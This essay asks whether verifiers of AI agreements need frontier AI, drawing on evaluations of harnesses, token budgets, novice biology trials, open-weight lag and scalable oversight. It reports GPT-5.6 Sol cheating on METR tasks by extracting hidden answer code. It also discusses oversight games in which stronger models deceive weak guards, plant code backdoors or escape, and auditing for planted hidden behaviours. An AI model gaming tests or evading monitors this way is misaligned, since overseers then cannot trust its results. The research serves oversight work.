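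In ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise the conversation when it grew long (compaction). The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap was nearly as large when both tests used the maximum setting (62.7% and 98.6%), and more than twice as large when both used the "low" setting (17.5% and 98.0%). The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

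ARC Prize considers both results legitimate because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other harness measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A verifier looking for dangerous abilities mainly needs the second kind of result, since a capable user would choose the better harness. If a treaty banned models that score above 90%, whether Astra was banned would depend on which harness the verifier used.

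OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, so they read through some of its attempts. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on the two settings it uses in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

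Neither improvement required the evaluator to have a stronger model. ARC Prize needed to know which settings suited the model. OpenAI already knew, and had good reason to tell ARC Prize because it wanted a higher score. A developer whose model had to stay below a limit would have an incentive to stay quiet. An agreement could therefore require developers to hand over the set-up they use in their own products, and inspectors could check that the test used the same settings. This would not reveal a better set-up that the developer kept secret or never discovered.

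### How long the model is allowed to work

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A program counts the steps a model completes, so the evaluators don't need to judge how clever the attack was.

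In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's unreleased model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. The model got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before the control system, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems.

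AISI was right to be cautious. It later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in development. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as reliable on The Last Ones. The 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 65% for the older version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because one genuine success proves that the model has the ability. Both versions had the same name, so an authentic evaluation has to identify the exact weights tested.

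These successes came on simulated networks that had no defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

These results depend heavily on how many tokens a model can use on each attempt, which evaluators usually cap. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million would have recorded only failures, however often it repeated the test.

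AISI also measured how the token budget affects time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The longest tasks run out of budget first. An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. AISI has tested this pattern only for cyber and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot.

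*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in areas including mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. It gave the models larger compute budgets, summaries of their earlier work and repeated chances to submit an answer. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a cap that was adequate for last year's models may hide more of what this year's models can do. The gains varied by benchmark, however, and on a set of difficult medical questions every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

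Buying more running time is easier than building a frontier model. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of the 71 short cyber tasks in the suite McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,600. Longer tasks are more expensive. In an experiment described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, AI agents could spend up to $10,000 per attempt trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Five attempts at each of 50 such tasks could cost $2.5 million.

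Evaluators can't always tell whether they have given a model enough tokens to show what it can do. AISI found that success rates on its short cyber tasks rose by about the same amount each time it doubled the token budget, and about 8% of the tasks took a model between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on the two simulated networks and found that progress also rose with the budget without leveling off. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. AISI is working on ways to predict results at large budgets from tests at smaller ones, which would make it easier to give an upper estimate, although a prediction can miss a sudden jump.

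### Running out of hard tasks

To place an upper bound on a model's ability, evaluators need tasks that the model fails even in a good set-up. The research non-profit METR gives models software tasks and either times human experts on the same tasks or estimates how long they would take. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more.

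According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few failures to help it bound the model's ability. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. AISI had the same problem with its short cyber tasks, which take an expert at most 12 hours. Newer models solved almost all of the longest ones even with a small token budget.

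With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the further problem of deciding what counted as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
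|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Under a treaty limit of 24 hours, they would not have established whether the model complied, because one calculation put it below the limit and the others put it far above. Cheating is evidence of some ability, since finding a flaw in a test can take skill, but it doesn't show that the model could have done the intended work. The parties would have to agree in advance how to count cheating.

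METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This is a partial exception to the second premise, because METR judged the model's limits without first drawing out its full ability. But a verifier that did the same would rely on figures from the party it was inspecting. It would also assume that progress had been gradual, and a state with a secret breakthrough could exploit that assumption.

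Evaluators can write harder tasks, but they need experts to design them and establish the right answers, which is slow for tasks that take weeks. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues judge that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

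One of those tasks, designing new AI evaluations, bears directly on whether an evaluator needs its own AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So at least in late 2026, an evaluator could not rely on publicly available frontier AI to design its tests. That may change quickly, and AI can help with parts of the work, such as writing software for a test.

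Once experts have written the answers, grading can be easy. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, ordinary programs scored five of the seven benchmarks. For the other two, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, compared the tested models' answers with known solutions or with criteria written by doctors. GPT-4o mini was far weaker than the models it graded.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tasks a program can grade are tidier than what people do in their jobs, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the charts suggest. If he is right, such tasks can make test scores overstate practical ability even while small budgets and poor harnesses make scores understate it, and an evaluator can't assume that these errors cancel out.

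### Testing people as well as models

A ban on models that give substantial help in making a biological weapon requires a different kind of measurement, in which the evaluator compares people who have the model with people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

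Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, without a protocol or any technical help from staff. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

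The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though the difference could have been due to chance. It also tended to get further through the steps of each procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore slightly reduce the chance of success or more than double it.

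So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, roughly four times as many as this trial had. This trial took about 23,000 hours of participants' time.

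Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Someone with more practice might have got more out of the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. However, they gave participants the laboratory and materials, which a real group would have to obtain.

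An evaluator's own frontier AI would have done little to speed this up, because cells take days to grow and people need weeks to learn. The sessions ended in August 2025 and the paper came out the following February, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models. A verifier could run such trials regularly to learn how test scores relate to how much models help people in practice, but it couldn't finish one for every new model without delaying releases by months. For most models it would need a faster substitute, such as written questions or partial laboratory tasks, even though strong scores on those may not translate into success in the laboratory.

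### What money, law and access can supply

For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided both the finished model and a "railfree" version that presumably had fewer restrictions. It also provided the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness. An outsider with an ordinary customer account would have had much less access. However, OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

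A law or treaty could turn this kind of access into a right, but it would still need evaluators who could use the access in time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for a compulsory evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before each release. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release its model anyway. Khan points out that the rule would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to meet its deadlines.

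Governments start with some advantages, such as classified intelligence, secure computers, and specialists in biological and nuclear weapons. Khan notes that the US government lacks the access, methods and talent that frontier developers have, but thinks it could acquire them. With only about five leading developers to assess, a government team might be faster than a new industry of private auditors. Using secret expertise would require clearances and agreements between agencies. This would be even harder for an international body, because its members would have to share those secrets with each other.

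National institutes have had very different budgets. Britain gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million in 2023, while the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. A suite of cyber tests costing a few thousand dollars is a minor expense for either budget. Individual evaluation projects can also be small. METR's November update lists 11 contributors, and the paper by McFadyen and colleagues has five authors, though both build on software and tasks made by others. Skilled staff are probably a tighter constraint than money, since the developers are trying to hire the same people.

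### Claims an evaluator can settle without frontier AI

AISI, METR and ARC Prize don't develop frontier models, although their staff may use commercial ones. They have still shown that frontier models can do things nobody had seen AI do before. An evaluator like these can prove that a model has an ability whenever a program, a known answer or a laboratory result can confirm that it succeeded. The evaluator only needs to draw out enough of that ability to exceed the agreement's limit. The second premise is therefore false when the goal is to prove a breach.

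Such an evaluator can also establish whether a model passes a fixed test, and drafters could base a capability rule on one. For example, the rule could require that a model fail to take over an agreed test network in 50 attempts, each with 100 million tokens and the developer's own harness. Fifty failures would put the success rate in that set-up below about 6%. The parties could then dispute whether the test was hard enough, but not whether the model had passed. They would have to replace the test as attackers found better methods, and keep its details secret so that developers couldn't train for it.

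The parties can also measure how much a model helps novices, if they can wait for a trial and recruit enough people. The results would apply only to the models and users in the trial, so an agreement would need a rule for extending them to newer models.

An evaluator without frontier AI can't settle the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability in every set-up, or give a reliable upper bound on the ability of a model that solves the evaluator's hardest tasks. The second premise is largely right here, because a failure is weak evidence of inability unless the evaluator has got close to the model's best performance. But having frontier AI doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will get that close. OpenAI had built GPT-5.6 Sol and was still surprised by the effect of two settings on its score. A more capable assistant might help evaluators find such improvements sooner, and its usefulness to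 a verifier depends on how many they would otherwise miss.

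## How far behind a verifier's own AI can be

The third premise of the argument that verification requires frontier AI is that drawing out and judging a model's abilities takes AI about as capable as the model. An international body would probably have weaker AI, at least at first. How much this matters depends on how quickly its checks get worse as its AI falls further behind the models it is checking. Researchers have only begun to measure this.

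### Three measures of the gap

The capability gap can be measured in time, benchmark scores, or success at a particular task. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines it in time for open-weight models, which anyone can download. If an open-weight model with score S came out on date D, and the first closed model to score at least S came out on date T, the gap is D − T.

In June 2026, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4-month gap is the age of the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched, not the time open-weight developers would need to reach 60.

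Measuring the gap in time can therefore give a very different impression from measuring it in scores. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that on a later version of the index, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 points and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Yet *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on 3 December. Both could be right if closed models had just improved sharply, although the two comparisons may use different scores.

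The gap in scores also depends on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, both too close to the maximum for the test to show how far apart the models are. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

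Developers can also train for public tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can reduce performance.

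A verifier mainly needs to know how often its AI would succeed at a specific job, and an AI can get a moderate average score while failing completely at that job. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark about exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, mostly by completing intermediate steps. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best US models achieved it in an average of 20.

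### How far behind open-weight models are

A verifier that can't build or borrow frontier AI can download an open-weight model if it has the chips to run one. Its AI therefore doesn't have to be much further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models are.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far open-weight models lag on general and specialised tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and closed models on short tasks and simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index to compare GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, with closed models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an overall estimate for another Chinese model.

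| Source and date | Models | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading open-weight models | General | 3 months |
| Digital Watch, on tests in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open-weight models | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months on short tasks, 7 on networks |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Leading open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
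| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

These figures don't show a clear trend, because they come from different tests. AISI did find that the cyber lag had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities, so the figure is weak evidence of how far behind a verifier would be in biology.

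The lag could also grow for reasons that are unrelated to verification and that a body relying on open-weight models could not control. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Tom's Hardware suggests that these companies could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter US rules on renting out chips in Asia and closed developers' efforts to prevent distillation.

All these estimates compare models that people outside the developer could test. If an inspected party keeps its best model private for three months, a verifier whose AI is seven months behind the public frontier is ten months behind that model.

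### From months to task length

A lag in months means more if it can be turned into a difference in the work that two models can do. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *d* months, a model that is *L* months behind can complete tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(L/d).

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a four-month lag gives a factor of about 1.8 and a seven-month lag about 2.8. But the doubling time is disputed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests up to 2025, gives roughly eight months for cyber tasks.

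| Lag | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8 times shorter | 1.4 times shorter |
| 7 months | 2.8 times shorter | 1.8 times shorter |
| 10 months | 4.4 times shorter | 2.4 times shorter |

For example, if a frontier model can reliably do cyber tasks that take an expert 14 hours, a model seven months behind can do tasks that take about 5 hours at the faster rate, or 7 to 8 hours at the slower one. This gap hardly matters for a job that divides into short pieces, such as checking a thousand separate log files, but it matters much more when the verifier has to consider a whole system at once.

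The conversion assumes steady progress. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI says its lag estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. Just after such a jump, a verifier could be much further behind than the lag calculated with the formula.

### Games between weak guards and strong opponents

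Task length measures what a model can do, and a verifier also has to catch an opponent that is trying to fool it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games. In each, a model called the Guard tries to stop a model called the Houdini from deceiving it or escaping. They paired stronger and weaker models in both roles and gave each model an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

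1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

They then compared these ratings with the models' general Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap in general Elo means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times out of 11. They used the fitted trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap.

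| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers work out which player is secretly against them | Helps Guards more than Houdinis | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Helps Guards, makes little difference to Houdinis | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a fault hidden in a short program | Helps Houdinis much more than Guards | 10.0% |
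| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional company's AI from escaping | Helps Guards, makes little difference to Houdinis | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is worse than it looks, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

How much a lag hurts depends on how strongly general ability affects performance as a Guard. Suppose a Guard as capable as its opponent would win half its games. If its game rating falls by one point for every point it trails in general ability, a Guard 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. If its game rating falls by only a quarter of a point, it wins 36%. In Backdoor Code, general ability had almost no effect on Guards' performance, so a more capable Guard would have helped little. More capable Houdinis did better mainly because their altered programs were more likely to work. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no harder to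 spot.

The percentages take into account the use of a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. A verifier might use such a chain to approach the frontier in small steps. But every check has to work, and if each of three checks works 80% of the time, all three work only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that a single step is best when the game favours the Houdini.

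These estimates are not forecasts of how an inspectorate would do. They rely on straight lines fitted to the results, and the line for Backdoor Code predicts much worse results for the Guards than the games showed. Even the strongest Houdinis did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest Guards. The Houdinis were instructed to deceive but not trained to do it, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and another language model judged each wargame. The experiment does show that the same gap can affect tasks very differently, which makes a single permitted lag for all of a verifier's work hard to justify.

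### Debate, critics and weak judges

A weak judge may do better if strong models point out each other's mistakes. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate after a debate, and there was some evidence that they improved as the debaters became more capable. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped when only the debaters could read the source article, though less than letting the judge read it too. Results were mixed on tasks where the debaters had no such advantage. Consultancy is also easy to beat. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes earlier experiments with people in which many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

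*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps to explain why debate sometimes fails. It used code and logic problems whose answers a program can check. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. The critic improved the judge's decisions only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Debate had no effect in two of the pairings, where the critic was about as good as the judge and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic was involved.

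One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This suggests a cheap arrangement for a verifier, in which a strong critic points to a suspicious line of code and a weaker model, an ordinary program or an engineer confirms the problem. The verifier can test beforehand whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge actually checks the critic's claims. It still has to find a strong critic it can trust. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which would be especially worrying if the inspected party supplied both debaters.

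The best format may also depend on the size of the gap. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing for opposite sides. With one pair of models, this raised the weakest judges' results by an average of 6.3% compared with debate, but lowered those of two stronger groups of judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. Weak judges apparently find an agreed explanation easier to check than two clever arguments. However, the models' agreement could mislead a judge if both have a reason to hide the same thing.

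People may be better judges than weak AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) kept the debater the same and varied the judge, after measuring each judge's accuracy on the subject. Its title gives the main result. The people were not experts in the subject, so an inspectorate might gain more from pairing human judges with a strong critic than from replacing them with its own weaker model. Human judges are slow, however, so they would have to concentrate on the most important disputes.

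Theorists have also proved that some forms of debate, and some single-prover methods, protect against dishonest models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the human's role in these proofs differs from simply deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The guarantees therefore don't automatically apply to an inspector who questions a chatbot.

### Auditing agents and the value of a clean result

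A verifier could also give an AI agent tools to investigate a model directly. *AuditBench* (2026) tests how well this works on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. The models differ in the technique used to plant the behaviour and in how strongly they were trained against discovery, with two variants of each. *AuditBench* compares how often an agent finds the behaviour when given different tools.

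AuditBench is meant to show which tools help most, but a verifier could use the same design to measure how much a lag in its own AI reduces detection. It would keep the tools and target models the same, run last year's and this year's best AI as auditors, and compare their detection rates. That would test the third premise more directly than an estimate of the lag in months.

The detection rate determines what a clean result is worth. Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a forbidden hidden behaviour, and that its auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds such behaviours 90% of the time and reports nothing, the chance falls to

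(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

With a detection rate of 50%, it falls only to 11%, and with 10%, it barely drops, to 18%. In this example, a verifier whose lag reduced its detection rate from 90% to 50% would still catch half of all violations, which might be enough to deter a cautious state, but its clean results would reassure the other parties much less.

An agreement could therefore set a minimum detection rate instead of a maximum lag. Before each round of inspections, a neutral team would plant known violations in test models or code, and the verifier would have to find an agreed share of them. The measured rate would hold only for violations like those planted, and the team would need enough skill to make them realistic.

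### Testing three kinds of check

For an exact check, the verifier's AI can be any distance behind. Engels and colleagues show why with a simple game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by reaching 1, 6, 11 and 16 along the way, however intelligent the opponent is. Checking a fingerprint of a model's weights is similar, as long as nobody has tampered with the equipment. The verifier needs no AI for checks of this kind, and the third premise is false for them.

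Reviewing code allows a narrower gap. Suppose inspectors have to confirm that a declared training program uses only approved techniques, and the developer has disguised a forbidden one. The inspectors' model can flag odd passages for an engineer to examine, even if it couldn't have invented the technique. A model seven months behind may still be good enough when it is shown where to look. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

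An inspector rarely gets such a clear hint. Without one, an older model may miss far more than a newer one, as Mozilla's searches of Firefox suggested. A forbidden technique spread across many files would also be harder to find than the short backdoors in the experiments. A lag of a few months seems tolerable for this work if people confirm the findings, but several years is probably too long.

The verifier can also keep the declared code and search it again later with better AI. With a seven-month lag, it might then find a violation about seven months late instead of missing it entirely. The prospect of later discovery would still discourage a state that fears being exposed, but the discovery would come too late if the forbidden run had already produced a dangerous model.

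To rule out unknown abilities, a verifier may need AI as capable as the developer's. Suppose that in July 2026 a verifier whose best AI was Kimi K3 had to decide whether a new US model could take over a browser. Kimi K3's failure in all 41 tasks would not have helped the verifier decide, but the verifier could have run the US model on the same tasks and had a program count the successes, because somebody had already thought of the ability and written a test for it. If the developer instead claimed that its model had no dangerous cyber abilities of any kind, the verifier would have to think of attacks that nobody had tried. Its AI would be least useful for finding attacks that only a stronger model could devise.

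The third premise is most convincing here, but it may overstate how much an equally capable AI would help an evaluator. That AI could share the inspected model's blind spots, and the evaluator would still have no way to tell when it had checked for every ability.

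## Making developers prove compliance

When a developer claims that its model has no dangerous cyber abilities, an agreement could require the developer to supply the evidence, so that the verifier only has to audit that evidence. The developer has the model, the staff who know how to get the best performance out of it, and the most capable AI to help them. It would also have the burden of proof, so it could not release the model until it had made a convincing case.

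Someone would still have to draw out the model's full ability, as the second premise of the argument for frontier AI requires, but the developer would do it instead of the verifier. Even if this takes AI about as capable as the model, which is the third premise, the verifier would not need AI that capable, provided that judging the evidence is much easier than producing it.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

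The developer would set out its argument and evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) divides the arguments an AI developer can make into four kinds.

| Argument | What the developer claims | What a reviewer must judge |
|---|---|---|
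| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Whether the tests represent the danger, and whether the elicitation was good enough |
| Control | The model could not cause a catastrophe with the safeguards in place | Whether the people or AI that attacked the safeguards tried hard enough |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause great harm but behaves well | Whether good behaviour in tests will continue elsewhere |
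| Deference | Credible AI advisers say the model is safe | Whether the advisers are competent and honest |

An agreement has to specify which kinds of argument can show compliance. If it bans models that can give substantial help in making a biological weapon, only an inability argument will do. A control argument might show that safeguards stop anyone from getting that help, which would satisfy a rule about the model's conduct, but the model could still have the banned ability.

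*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability arguments, for which evaluators have relatively well-established methods. Once models acquire dangerous abilities, developers will have to use the other arguments, which lack such methods. Mistakes will probably also do more harm by then.

These later arguments demand more of the reviewer. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes. A reviewer without such models would find it hard to tell whether the teams had missed a way out or held back. To assess an argument from trustworthiness, the reviewer has to extrapolate from tests to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, tells NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult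 to make sure results mean much outside the settings tested. An argument from deference raises the borrowed-evaluator problem again, because the reviewer has to trust an AI that could have a blind spot.

### A worked example of an inability case

Suppose an agreement bans the release of any model that would let someone with ordinary computer skills take over a well-defended company network. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how a developer could argue that its model can't do this. The developer divides that claim into narrower ones until it can support each with evidence.

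The developer first describes how the harm could happen. For example, a novice might have the model break into a network, spread through it and avoid setting off alarms. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, safe substitutes for the real attack, such as taking over three simulated networks in 30 steps each. These tasks should be somewhat easier than a real attack, so that a model that fails them would also fail at the attack. The reviewer needs a security expert to judge whether they are, but not a frontier model.

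Next, the developer removes the model's safety restrictions, gives it the best available harness and 100 million tokens per attempt, and makes 60 attempts on each network. Every attempt fails, so the model's success rate on each network in that set-up is probably below about 5%.

The developer still has to show that a better set-up wouldn't change the result. It could show that the model's progress levelled off long before the tokens ran out, and that extra training on similar tasks didn't help. It could also have two teams search separately for improvements and use the overlap to estimate how many both had missed, as ecologists do when they count animals. If one team finds 20 improvements, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

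20 × 15 / 12 = 25.

Together the teams have found 23 of an estimated 25 improvements, so about two remain. If only five improvements appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 60, and the teams would have missed 30. The true number is probably higher than the estimate, because both teams tend to find the easy improvements and miss the difficult ones.

The reviewer can also ask how close the model came. If it never got past step 12 of 30, it would have to get 2.5 times as far to finish. The reviewer could reasonably want a wider margin than that, because changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, although puzzle scores and steps in a cyberattack aren't directly comparable.

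For a spot check, the reviewer picks 20 of the 180 attempts at random and reads the transcripts, mainly to see whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because the test software crashed. If the software crashed in 18 attempts, the sample has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer can use signed chip records to confirm that the declared tests ran on the right model. The reviewer then tries a few set-ups that the developer didn't report. If the model succeeds in even one, the claim that it can't take over the network is false.

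If the reviewer still has doubts, the model stays unreleased while the developer gathers more evidence, so a slow review costs the developer money. Under a system with a deadline, such as OpenAI's proposal for compulsory US evaluations, the public would be exposed to a model that nobody has cleared if the reviewer missed the deadline.

### What METR found in Anthropic's evidence

The closest practical example is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report and answered more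 than two dozen questions. METR found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's later claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to show whether this was true, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines in detail.

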